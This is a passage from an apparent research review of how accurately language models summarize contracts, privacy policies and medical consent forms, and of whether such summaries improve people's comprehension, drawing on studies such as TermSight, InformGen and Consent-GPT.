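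That would explain GPT-4o's answer when Dewri asked what information the IEEE may share with third parties. The model drew mostly on the policy's one paragraph about third parties and left out details in other paragraphs, including that the IEEE may give a user's company or institution statistics on how much they use its products. An employee might care about that more than about anything in the third-party paragraph. When Dewri told the model to read each paragraph carefully and list the data, it found more of these details, but not all of them.

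Some documents are difficult because their clauses interact. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested language models on whether each of ten life-insurance contracts would cover 58 situations, such as an accidental death. The three most complex contracts were among the five that produced the most errors for a majority of the models. One of these was a joint survivorship policy, which insures two people together. To work out what happens if one of them dies with a loan outstanding, a model must combine the terms on deaths, loans and interest.

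Sometimes the summarizer never receives the relevant text. Under the IEEE's privacy policy, co-sponsors' policies also apply to people who register for certain conferences, so a summary of the IEEE's policy alone can't cover everything that happens to their data. Chen and colleagues warn that TOSense, a browser tool, may collect only part of a website's terms if the site loads its pages in an unusual way.

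TOSense avoids the risks of paraphrasing by quoting the terms, but it can quote the wrong passage. Chen and colleagues generated a question from each statement in a website's terms and tested whether the passage TOSense quoted matched the statement's topic. With only five broad topics, it matched 44.5% of the time for Microsoft's terms, the top score, and 26% of the time for X's. But a passage picked at random would match at least a fifth of the time. With 80 narrower topics, where chance matches are much less likely, the scores were 32% for Microsoft and 18.5% for X.

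Keeping summaries short causes other errors. Dewri argues that a model that has to keep its answer short tends to favor commonly relevant details over edge cases. This is reasonable for a news story, but much of a contract is about edge cases, such as the injuries covered by the daycare waiver.

Models also tend to reproduce what is typical. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about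 how deals work and the rest from the contract's own language.

A summarizer has an easier task, because it is given the clause. But the same expectations may still distort its paraphrase of an unusual term, the kind readers most need to be warned about. Some people may find AI summaries very reliable because they try them on ordinary contracts, where a model could get most of the terms right from expectations alone.

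Docusign had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Its chief executive, Allan Thygesen, described it in a February 2026 interview with The Verge, *Docusign's CEO on the dangers of trusting AI*. Human reviewers rated the company's AI tools for extracting data from agreements as very accurate on publicly available contracts. On customers' private agreements, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Thygesen didn't give the starting figure, but if it was 90%, the share of wrong results rose from 10% to 25%. He said the drop turned a useful first draft into something people felt they had to redo.

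Thygesen says Docusign has since regained most of the lost accuracy, thanks to 150 million private agreements that customers have allowed its AI to process. This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns extracting data rather than writing summaries. Still, it suggests a problem with much of the published research, which tests models on the public terms of companies like Spotify and Netflix. Models have probably processed many copies of those terms in training. A lease or employment contract is usually private, so a summarizer may do worse on it than the published results suggest.

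Other errors begin with the source document. Spotify's terms state that a dissatisfied user's only remedy is to uninstall the software and stop using the service, but they also cap the damages Spotify might have to pay at the greater of $30 and the user's payments over the previous year. To be both clear and faithful, a summary has to point out that these provisions are hard to reconcile.

Privacy policies often pair a reassuring statement with a less reassuring detail. According to the IEEE's policy, the organization doesn't share people's information with advertisers without consent. The policy adds that advertisers can choose the characteristics of the people who see their ads and may place a cookie in the browser of anyone who clicks. A summary that included only the first statement would be faithful to the text but would mislead most readers.

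### Which errors have become rarer?

Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of newer models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu, totaling 52,601 words. In one task, the models had to record which types of data the policies mentioned, who received the data and why. In the best configuration, 93.4% of what the model reported was correct. Its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 88.2%, which implies that it found about 84% of what was there. An older tool that relied on fixed patterns was correct 98.2% of the time but, by the same calculation, found only about half.

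Omissions also outnumbered false statements when the researchers compared the models with experts who had labeled an older set of policies. The experts' labels matched 82% of the models' labels for data that companies collect themselves and 91% for data that they share with others, but the models found only about 71% of the experts' labels in each category. Some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) found that some discrepancies between its researchers' readings of privacy policies and a model's were human errors, including items overlooked in long policies.

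False statements were much more common when Aryal and colleagues asked the models to find contradictions within a policy. Only 18 of the 120 contradictions the models reported were real. In one false alarm, a model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users but a US company as the contact for privacy questions. One real contradiction was in TikTok's policy, which rules out sharing personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising but, in a long sentence elsewhere, allows sharing with business partners for advertising. Users could catch false alarms by checking the policy, but few people who want a summary will do that.

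Summaries of court cases show the same imbalance. *Gavel* (2026) compared AI summaries with checklists of facts about each case and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave too little detail about an item much more often than too much (median rates of 76.5% and 26.5%). The model was nearly perfect on filing dates but scored between 0 and 0.12, out of 1, on three categories of settlement details. It generally did best on facts with a single value. A contract's price is a single value, but its cancellation rules may include a deadline, a fee and several exceptions.

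A more recent model left out a great deal even when reviewing a single clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* (October 2026) describes a test in which AI systems reviewed clauses from Japanese model contracts on behalf of a client. The official commentary on each clause provided three to six points that a good review should mention. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned 47.5% of them, but scored 97.8% at drafting a contract from a list of agreed terms. Reviewing a clause requires more judgment than summarizing it, and a review can be useful without making every point in the commentary. But splitting documents into chunks and uneven attention across a long text can't explain omissions in a review of a single clause.

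None of these tests repeats the 2023 ones, so they allow only a rough comparison. Errors caused by chunking have probably become much rarer, because current models can process most consumer contracts whole. Models also seem to invent content rarely when describing a policy, but they still do so often when asked to look for faults. Omissions have declined less. It is harder to tell whether newer models better preserve qualifiers, legal meaning and tone, because none of the 2026 tests measured these directly.

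### Should companies write policies for machines?

If vague and scattered drafting causes some of the errors, better source documents might prevent them. Przemysław Pałka and colleagues argue for this in *No More Trade-Offs*, a paper from around the start of 2024. When only people read privacy policies, companies had to choose between a complete policy and one that people could understand, and the result often told users very little. They think language models remove the need to choose. They propose that the law require comprehensive policies, even if this makes them longer, and that people ask a model about the parts that concern them. They tested the idea by asking ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, questions about policies in their proposed format, and it did relatively well.

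One objection is that the researchers wanted their policies to be clear, while many companies benefit from vagueness. A company that promises to share data only with "trusted partners" can add new partners without changing its policy. The law would have to define "comprehensive" precisely enough to stop this, and regulators would have to check whether the longer policies were accurate.

The proposal also depends on people asking good questions. GPT-4o's answers about the IEEE improved when Dewri changed the wording, but Dewri already knew what was missing. Someone who just asks for a summary could be worse off, because a summary of the same length would cover a smaller share of a longer policy. People who read policies without AI could also be worse off, and the GDPR currently requires companies to give information in a concise form partly for their benefit.

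The case for unambiguous policies is stronger than the case for long ones. If the IEEE had used a table to list each type of data with its purpose and recipients, GPT-4o would have had less need to guess why the IEEE collects emergency contacts, and would probably have found more of the data the IEEE shares. The table would also help people who read the policy themselves.

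## What changes when AI simplifies a medical consent form?

Hospitals and researchers use language models in three ways during the consent process. A model can simplify an existing form. It can also use a clinical trial's protocol, the detailed plan that researchers follow, to write the summary at the start of the trial's consent form. Or it can answer a patient's questions in conversation. A simplified form is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can compare it with the original.

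### Rewriting the forms hospitals already use

In April 2023, US researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite the surgical consent forms of 15 academic medical centers at the average American reading level while keeping their content and meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026), a review, reports that the median grade level fell from 13.9, about the first year of college, to 8.9. Three doctors and a malpractice defense attorney compared the versions and judged that all 15 forms had kept their content and were still legally sufficient.

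A hospital would want that kind of review, but these reviewers belonged to the research team and knew which version was which. The forms also covered surgery in general and didn't mention any particular operation, so they contained few specific risks for GPT-4 to omit.

*Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent* (Mirza, 2024) describes how the largest health system in Rhode Island used AI to make its own consent forms more readable. In most other studies, no patient relied on the rewritten forms.

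Forms for a specific operation are a harder test of simplification. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the forms that seven South Korean hospitals use for liver resection, the removal of part of the liver. GPT-4o rewrote them for a seventh-grader, under instructions to keep all essential information. The average form shrank from 1,487 words to 1,113 and became easier to read on two Korean readability indexes. At least two of seven liver surgeons then rated each version without knowing whether AI had edited it. The average score for describing risks fell from 2.29 to 1.92, and for overall impression from 2.21 to 1.71.

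The researchers analyzed the drop in the risk score in two ways. The simpler test compared seven "before" averages with seven "after" averages and gave a p-value of .06. If the rewriting had made no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%. The second analysis, a linear mixed-effects model, accounted for some surgeons grading more harshly and some hospitals starting with better forms. It estimated the same drop of 0.37 points, but with less uncertainty, and the p-value fell to .01.

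The second result is more persuasive, but it still comes from only seven forms. The risk score fell at six hospitals and rose at one. The researchers also tested four scores, which made a false positive more likely. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .0125, which the risk score barely meets and the overall impression score (.03) does not. The study offers moderate evidence that specialists thought the risk descriptions had become worse. It can't show whether patients understood less, because no patients took part.

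The changes to the text help explain why scores were lower even though the surgeons reported no explicit omissions. GPT-4o generally kept the list of complications but often cut what the form said about each one. The simplified forms still listed liver failure and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, but often left out how serious they could be, including their high probability in certain conditions and later effects such as an electrolyte imbalance. A reviewer checking only the list of complications would find nothing missing, but a patient with one of those conditions would no longer learn that it increased the danger.

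### Why readability scores miss lost risks

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which many of these studies use, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The invented warning "Up to one in ten patients may develop liver failure, which can be fatal" has 14 words and 20 syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 6.7. Rewriting it as "Your liver may not work well for a while" lowers the grade to 1.0 but removes both the probability and the danger of death. "Up to one in ten patients get liver failure. It can be fatal" keeps both and has a grade of 2.4. A hospital that chose the rewrite with the lowest grade would pick the one that hides the risk. Changing "one in ten" to "one in two" in the original wouldn't affect its grade.

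This problem is more basic than Arbel's complaint that readability formulas disagree with one another, because even a perfect formula would measure only how hard the remaining words are to read.

Plain language doesn't have to weaken a warning. In the 15 US forms, GPT-4 changed "respiratory failure" to "losing ability to breathe", which sounds at least as serious. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 33 studies, reports mixed results from studies that measured both readability and quality. When GPT-3.5 simplified its answers about ear, nose and throat conditions, their reading-ease score rose from 38.9 to 55.1, but their quality score fell by 11.6%. GPT-4 lowered the reading level of its urology answers from grade 12.2 to 7.5 and kept their quality high.

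Readability formulas don't measure tone either. In another study in the review, GPT-3.5 wrote leaflets on four common pain medications that were harder to read than the existing ones but more positive in tone. The existing leaflets' more serious tone may suit a drug with serious side effects.

### Summarizing a trial from its protocol

The summary at the start of a trial's consent form should help people decide whether to join. *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Mistral 8x22B, an open model, could write this summary. The study used four protocols from UMass Chan Medical School, on subjects including newborn care and COVID-19 tests. Eight of the paper's co-authors scored the AI and human summaries, with two assigned to each protocol.

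For accuracy and completeness on risks and discomforts, the AI summaries averaged 2.63 out of 3 and the human ones 2.38. The differences were not statistically significant for this or any other section. But with only eight ratings for each type of summary, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that the two were equally accurate.

The AI summaries did much better than the human ones on a checklist of 18 yes-or-no items, scoring 91% against 67% for understandability and 100% against 0% for "actionability". The actionability score depends on a single item, whether the text explains how to give consent. The researchers had also used the checklist to write the model's instructions, which gave the model an advantage over the human writers.

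The checklist has a more serious flaw in how it scores risk information. It awards one point for avoiding comparisons of numerical probabilities and another for including any description or list of possible side effects. A summary that named every risk without saying how likely any of them was would earn both points.

In one case, an evaluator found the human version more accurate because it included common discomforts of COVID-19 tests. The AI version left them out because the researchers had deliberately made the protocol its only source, and the protocol didn't mention them. The summary was faithful to the protocol but lacked information participants would probably want.

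*InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with 900 cancer trials, most with protocols of 50 to 100 pages. The system, also called InformGen, drafts four full sections of a consent form instead of the opening summary, but the task is similar. It first extracts two tables from the protocol: a schedule of what happens at each visit and a list of each procedure's risks. A person can correct these tables before the model, GPT-4o in the main tests, writes the sections and links its statements to the relevant passages. The paper compares this with a simpler system that used the same model but only retrieved passages that seemed relevant.

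The InformGen study measured compliance, the share of regulatory rules that a draft follows, separately from factual accuracy. It measured accuracy by counting how many key facts from the human-written form, up to five per section, the draft conveyed correctly. InformGen achieved nearly 100% compliance without human help, but its accuracy was lower. In a comparison on 100 trials, it got 75% of the key facts about procedures right, while the simpler system got only 30%, often because it had failed to retrieve the relevant details. In a test on 20 trials where people corrected the tables first, InformGen's accuracy across sections rose to 80–95%.

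A draft can therefore follow almost every rule about what to cover while misstating or omitting a quarter of the key facts about procedures. The accuracy measure can also overstate how well a draft covers a long list of risks. A cancer drug can have dozens of side effects, but a draft that conveyed the five selected facts would score 100% no matter what else it omitted.

Other researchers had GPT-4 summarize cancer trials' consent forms rather than their protocols. More than 80% of the people surveyed said the summaries improved their understanding, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026). GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the source text.

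### When AI adds to the form

In some studies, a model writes a consent form with no source document. Gaessler, Remschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Conventional versus Artificial Intelligence Oral Surgery Consent Forms*, compared 77 AI-written forms for ten procedures, such as tooth extraction, with 136 forms they found online. They used ChatGPT 3.5, Claude, Bard and Bing Chat, which were old models by the time the paper appeared in January 2026. Two surgical residents gave the AI forms a median score of 32.5 out of 55 and the online forms 27.5.

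The AI forms explained alternatives and the reasons for an operation better than the online forms did, in less than half the length. The online forms gave better instructions on how to behave before and after surgery. The comparison favors AI somewhat, because forms found through a web search may be worse than those a good clinic uses. Wang and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, in which no model produced a legally compliant consent form and the models covered less than a third of the required risks, procedural details and preparatory instructions.

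Another early study compared GPT-3.5's descriptions of six procedures with surgeons' own. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes the AI versions as more complete and accurate. A table in the review by Dababneh and colleagues gives the surgeons the higher score, but its columns are probably reversed. The same table gives another study's original leaflet 71 points and the AI version 62, even though the text describes the AI version as an improvement.

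Luo, Ma and colleagues tested newer models in *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they had GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 rewrite 33 Chinese consent forms for psychological counseling. Five experts, who didn't know which version they were reading, scored the forms on 20 topics, including confidentiality and complaints. The average score rose from 45 out of 100 to 53 with GPT-5 and 55 with Grok-4. Most of the gain came from making the forms more specific. Grok-4's versions were also about 40% longer than the originals.

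The source of the extra details is unclear. The researchers had told the models to preserve and supplement key information, and to follow ethical guidelines and Chinese law. The experts judged whether a form contained concrete details, but the scoring didn't require them to check those details with the university. If a model adds a complaints procedure that the counseling center doesn't have, the form gets a higher score but becomes less accurate. Inaccurate confidentiality terms could matter a great deal, since students may rely on them when deciding what to tell a counselor.

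Ten student volunteers also rated the forms, and their average "reading comprehension" score rose from 19 out of 30 to about 22 with both models. The score's name is misleading, because the volunteers rated qualities such as how clear, friendly and trustworthy the forms seemed, and weren't tested on their understanding.

### What have patients learned from it?

AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports one of the few studies to test patients on AI-written forms. The patients were about to have interventional radiology procedures, in which doctors use imaging to guide instruments through the body. Those who read forms GPT-4o wrote in Turkish scored 82.9% on comprehension, compared with 77.3% for those who read standard forms (p = .04). The gain is modest, about one more correct answer in 18. The standard forms were dense, so a careful human rewrite might have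 done as well.

A doctor can review and correct a consent form before any patient reads it, but a chatbot's answers go straight to the patient unless a doctor is supervising. In a trial that Dababneh and colleagues describe, patients who asked GPT-3 their questions about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood the risks significantly better than those who had the usual consent process with a doctor.

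Two other trials provide less direct evidence of understanding. In one, doctors rated the understanding of men who used GPT-4 before a vasectomy consultation at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for other patients. Their consultations were also about three minutes shorter. But the chatbot session was extra preparation, which may explain some of the benefit. In a pilot trial by Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, patients who used ChatGPT were less anxious about their knee replacements and more satisfied with the information. Lower anxiety doesn't necessarily mean that patients were better informed, because a chatbot that played down the risks could also reduce anxiety.

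Question-and-answer sessions can also leave large gaps. In a spinal surgery study from the same review, ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions covered only 48% of the standard consent form's content and added 22% new details. Surgeons judged most of the answers satisfactory but found serious medical errors in 1.3% of them. A real patient would ask far fewer than 139 questions and may not know to ask about the most important risk.

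The review's search ended in February 2025, and evidence from patients using 2026 models is hard to find. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary consultations for hip replacement with consultations that used either plain ChatGPT or a version that could retrieve reference material. A doctor supervised the AI, but the study focused on patients' preferences and satisfaction. A registered study (NCT07303517, listed on the trial-tracking website Syfrah) will test research consent text simplified by ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM.

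### Should hospitals delegate the consent conversation?

Surgeons in many countries already delegate part of the consent conversation to junior doctors. In *Consent-GPT* (2023), Allen, Earp and colleagues ask whether surgeons could delegate it to a language model instead. They imagine a patient, Jane, who has decided with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied. In the weeks before surgery, an app called Consent-GPT explains the operation and answers her questions. Her doctor receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day of the operation.

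The case for the app is strongest when the alternative is a rushed junior doctor. In a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among surgical interns in Ireland, 73% had never been supervised while obtaining consent. Patients often sign on the morning of the operation, with little time to think. An app would give them weeks, and the transcript would show exactly what it had told them. Allen and colleagues conclude that a model would probably be better than a junior doctor where delegation is acceptable, and that doctors might one day have a duty to use one.

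One objection is that the comparison with junior doctors sets a low standard, since hospitals could train them better or start the consent process earlier. The UK's General Medical Council also expects delegates to recognize when to refer a question to someone more senior, and Allen and colleagues accept that a language model can't assess its own abilities in this way. Some courts don't allow doctors to delegate the task even to other people. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a neurosurgeon hadn't obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explanation to his assistant.

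The app's sample explanation also omits a severe risk. It lists unintended pregnancy as a possible complication but doesn't mention that a pregnancy after this operation is more likely than usual to be ectopic, meaning it grows outside the womb and can be life-threatening. A patient who knows this can watch for early symptoms. A doctor reading the transcript would notice the omission only if they were looking for it.

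Many people also judge consent less favorably when an AI obtains it. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) showed 376 UK adults the same GPT-4-written conversation about gallbladder surgery. Depending on their group, participants read that the patient had talked to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI called Consent-GPT. About 88% of the Consent-GPT group at least somewhat agreed that the consent was valid, compared with 98% of the surgeon group. The gap in satisfaction was much larger, at 60% compared with 97%. Participants were also slightly more inclined to think that the patient could justifiably sue if the AI had obtained consent.

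The AI did worse in the experiment even though the app was available for two weeks and the human conversations lasted ten minutes on the morning of surgery. Since the explanation was the same, the result doesn't show that patients would learn less from an AI. It may still matter in practice, because a patient who distrusts the app may not take its warnings seriously. Participants rated their trust in medical advice at 8.4 out of 10 for doctors and 4.1 for specialized medical AI.

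*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (2025), a later paper by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, draws on the idea that people always depend on support from others to make decisions, and treats language models as another possible source of that support. This makes AI easier to defend as an addition to a doctor's explanation than as a replacement for it. The 2025 experiment likewise assumes that a clinician still assesses whether the patient is able to decide and is deciding freely.

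That requires a doctor to read the transcript, and Allen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would take less time than the current system. In their sample conversation, Jane tells the app that she isn't sure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app sensibly replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner, her doctor or a counselor. A doctor who checked only the signature would miss her doubts. Reading the exchange would give the doctor good reason to speak to Jane alone before operating.

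## Do people understand terms better after reading an AI summary?

An accurate summary of a contract can still leave the reader no better informed. Studies of how people read terms often merge four outcomes that should be kept separate: comprehension (whether people can answer questions about the terms correctly), confidence (whether they think they understand the terms), how much of the source document they read, and whether they agree to it. A summary could make people more confident without improving their comprehension, or improve their comprehension without changing anyone's decision.

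In *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*, Mori, Ito and colleagues gave 449 people short privacy policies for an invented step-counting app. The participants answered 63% of the questions about them correctly, while three models from mid-2024 averaged 85.2%. People struggled with technical terms that the models could have explained. But they also missed the questions the models missed, often because a policy scattered the relevant information or left it out. A summary may therefore help least with the passages people find hardest.

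### TermSight: easier reading, same quiz scores

The best evidence on contracts comes from *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026). The paper's reading tool, also called TermSight, uses GPT-4o to divide terms of service into short passages and summarize each one in at most 12 words. Summaries are red for passages that favor the company and green for those that favor the user. Clicking a summary shows the original text beside it.

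Twenty people in the US spent ten minutes reading one website's terms with TermSight and ten minutes reading another's in an ordinary layout with a table of contents. The terms came from Reddit and the shopping site Poshmark, with the sites' names changed, and each set contained 14 or 15 separate policies. On a six-question quiz after each session, participants averaged 2.00 correct answers with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They also wrote down what they had learned, recalling an average of 1.54 correct facts with TermSight and 1.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

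Participants nevertheless rated TermSight higher than the ordinary layout on all seven questions about their experience, including how well they understood the terms and how confident they were that they had found the relevant information. Nineteen of the 20 preferred TermSight.

With so few participants, the quiz could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores puts the true difference anywhere from about 0.9 fewer correct answers with TermSight to 0.6 more. The questions also required reading the original text, so participants who learned the gist of many clauses from the summaries may have got little credit for it.

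The most likely cause of this result is the amount of text. TermSight divided the social media site's terms into 759 passages and marked 172 as relevant to the kind of user the participants were playing. Six of those contained the answers to the quiz. Errors by the model probably don't explain the result, because the researchers checked 113 of the hypothetical scenarios that TermSight uses to explain difficult phrases and found only one false one. A newer model might write better summaries, but a reader with ten minutes would still have 172 to read.

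### Studies without a quiz

Two other studies of AI summaries relied on participants' own reports. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, tested PRISMe, a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to rate a website's privacy policy. It shows the rating as a smiley face and answers questions in a chat. Twenty-two people in Germany tried it on a news site, PayPal, four online bookstores and websites of their choice, and then gave interviews. All agreed that the simplified language improved their understanding. The study had no quiz or comparison group, so it shows only that participants found the explanations clear.

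The researchers also checked the chat's answers and found problems in 60 of 368. Some occurred because the extension had loaded only part of a policy. In 12 answers, the model left out relevant information unless the participant explicitly asked for it, and in another 12 it copied the policy's reassuring, marketing-like tone. Someone who received one of these answers could sincerely report understanding the policy better.

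In *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Ullah and colleagues (2026) studied 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, who had difficulty reading text-heavy phone screens. Only two could read a finance app's English privacy policy and explain it. The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarize the policies of 50 apps, many of which offered loans. They then used software to translate the summaries into Urdu and read them aloud.

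Participants rated their confidence in installing a financial app after seeing its app-store listing and again after hearing the summary. Among the men, 88% were confident at first and 86% were cautious after the summary. Fewer of the women (42%) became cautious. When the researchers added pictures of what could go wrong, such as a stranger tracking someone's home, more than 90% of both men and women were cautious.

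Pervez and colleagues measured wariness, though they describe it as better comprehension. They deliberately made the pictures alarming, which could put people off harmless apps too. Including harmless apps in the test would have shown whether participants had learned to tell them from harmful ones. The study also had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking. The figures call for some caution because the men's initial ratings add up to more than 100%.

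The caution was probably justified, though. Of the 50 apps, 40 asked for more access to the phone than they needed. Two lawyers checked ten of the summaries and found no invented practices. An accurate summary in a language people understand is probably better than a policy they can't read.

### The case against simplification

Legal scholars doubted the value of simpler terms long before language models could write them. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether simpler privacy policies made a difference, using an online survey about risky sexual behavior because most people would care who saw their answers. Before answering, respondents saw either one of six versions of the same privacy policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. Some versions followed the standard advice on clear writing, with plain titles and concrete examples, while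 others followed less of it or none. The simpler versions had little or no effect on how well respondents understood the policy, what they thought their rights were or how much they were willing to reveal.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the clearest version of the policy told respondents outright that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said. The people who saw the blank screen were also satisfied. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures don't work, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, which makes it harder to suspect them of fitting the analysis to the conclusion.

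Most people don't read the terms, so clearer text can't help them. Even those who do may not base their beliefs on the text. The University of Chicago Law School also describes an experiment in which Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit excerpts from policies on Google's analysis of emails and Facebook's facial recognition. Participants seem to have read the excerpts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to what they thought they had agreed to. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even if they had read only the vague version. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers focus on the language of a policy, while other people also draw on experience and what they already believe about companies.

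People may also understand the terms and not mind them. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw its privacy policy in one of six formats, none of them written by AI, and took a six-question quiz. In three of the formats, parents could consent whatever their score. In those groups, 107 of the 110 parents who got fewer than five answers right consented, as did 31 of the 32 who got five or six right.

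An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that a disclosure has failed. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also found almost no improvement in comprehension, which is stronger evidence of failure.

Warnings might do better than simpler wording. Mitts's *How Effective is Mandatory Disclosure?* tested an idea like the warning box that Ayres and Schwartz proposed. Participants chose between very similar providers with identical contracts, but one provider used a pop-up to warn them about unexpected terms. Three warnings had virtually no effect on participants' choices, but six did affect them. If this holds more widely, a summary that mentions one or two unwelcome terms in passing may not make anyone reconsider.

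### When does shorter text help?

Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Economic Curves* that simpler disclosures improved decisions when people had a reason to care about them. Each of their 300 participants accepted or rejected 36 privacy policies for hypothetical apps. Every policy came with a list of five "red flags", such as the use of GPS location. Participants won coins toward a prize for accepting a policy with no more than two red flags, lost coins for accepting a worse one, and neither won nor lost coins for rejecting one. Given these results, Ben-Shahar's (2017) statement to Congress that simplified privacy disclosures "will have no effect on the behavior of consumers" seems too strong.

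Participants chose best when the text was succinct and contained nothing irrelevant. Wordy text led them to accept more bad policies, while ten irrelevant items led them to reject more good ones. Higher stakes did much less to stop them from accepting bad policies than from rejecting good ones. Since accepting a bad policy is the more serious mistake for consent, this is a good reason to keep summaries concise. The irrelevant items also reduced accuracy more than the wordiness did, which suggests that choosing which terms to include matters more than rephrasing them.

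Bucher and colleagues also turned people's choices into a score for how comprehensible a text is:

C = 4 × ∫ (A(s) − 0.5) ds, from s = 0 to s = 0.5

Here s is the stake, or how much a choice could raise or lower the chance of winning the prize, and A(s) is the share of correct choices at that stake. On average, half of the policies were good, so someone who rejected them all would be right about half the time. The score therefore counts only accuracy above 0.5, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect choices. Unlike the readability formulas, it falls when important terms are buried among irrelevant ones. Researchers could use the same method to compare an AI summary with its source document.

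The results of the two experiments are compatible. Bucher and colleagues told participants exactly what to look for and paid them to find it, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had to work out for themselves what mattered in a policy they had to get past before taking a survey.

This difference supports the main reply to the skeptics, which is that an AI can do more than produce a static notice. It can ask what a person cares about, point to those terms and answer questions. In a preliminary study by Huang and colleagues, half of the 20 participants said that what they wanted to know depended on their values and how they would use the service. The trial in which heart patients asked GPT-3 their questions is also encouraging.

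People may understand contracts better if an AI summary is personalized or lets them ask questions, but there isn't yet good evidence that they do. TermSight was personalized and didn't improve comprehension, although participants used profiles the researchers had written instead of their own. PRISMe let people ask whatever they wanted, but nobody tested what they had learned.

### Does a good summary make people overconfident?

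The TermSight participants felt better informed but scored no higher. Méndez and Such (2026) report a milder version of this pattern in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*. In their study of 454 people, a format that explained the policy with animations as the reader scrolled seemed clearer than plain text and took less effort to read. Readers understood the policy about as well as with the other formats, though slightly less well than with a table modeled on nutrition labels. They were also about as confident in their answers, so a format can seem clearer without making people surer of what they know. The FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016) includes a similar result from medicine, where consent materials designed around patients greatly increased engagement but made no difference to critical decision factors.

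Ma and colleagues' experiment allows a more detailed comparison. All the parents had to scroll through the same full policy, but the researchers varied how they presented it and what they added.

| Format | Got at least 5 of 6 answers right on the first try | Felt they understood the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 81.5% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 81.9% |
| Highlights with plain-language notes | 20.8% | 86.7% |
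| Highlights, one section at a time | 30.6% | 87.8% |
| Highlights and notes, one section at a time | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Plain text followed by illustrated slides | 41.7% | 88.5% |

The share of parents who passed the quiz varied almost threefold, while the share who felt they understood the terms hardly changed. A company that tested these formats by asking customers whether they understood would learn very little about which one worked. But the table exaggerates the parents' overconfidence, because the researchers asked them whether they understood at the end of the study. By then, parents in three of the groups had seen the correct answers, and those in the other groups who had failed the quiz had reviewed the material and tried again.

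The slides are the closest of these formats to an AI summary. Each of the seven slides answered one question about the policy in simple language. Their high pass rate is encouraging, but no format clearly beat plain text once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Parents were also shown the slides after the full policy, so they saw the key terms twice. A second look seems to help in general. Of the 113 parents who failed and tried again, 75 improved their scores.

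### Does the summary replace the source document?

People could also read the summary instead of the terms, which matters most for those who would otherwise have read at least part of a lease or an employment contract.

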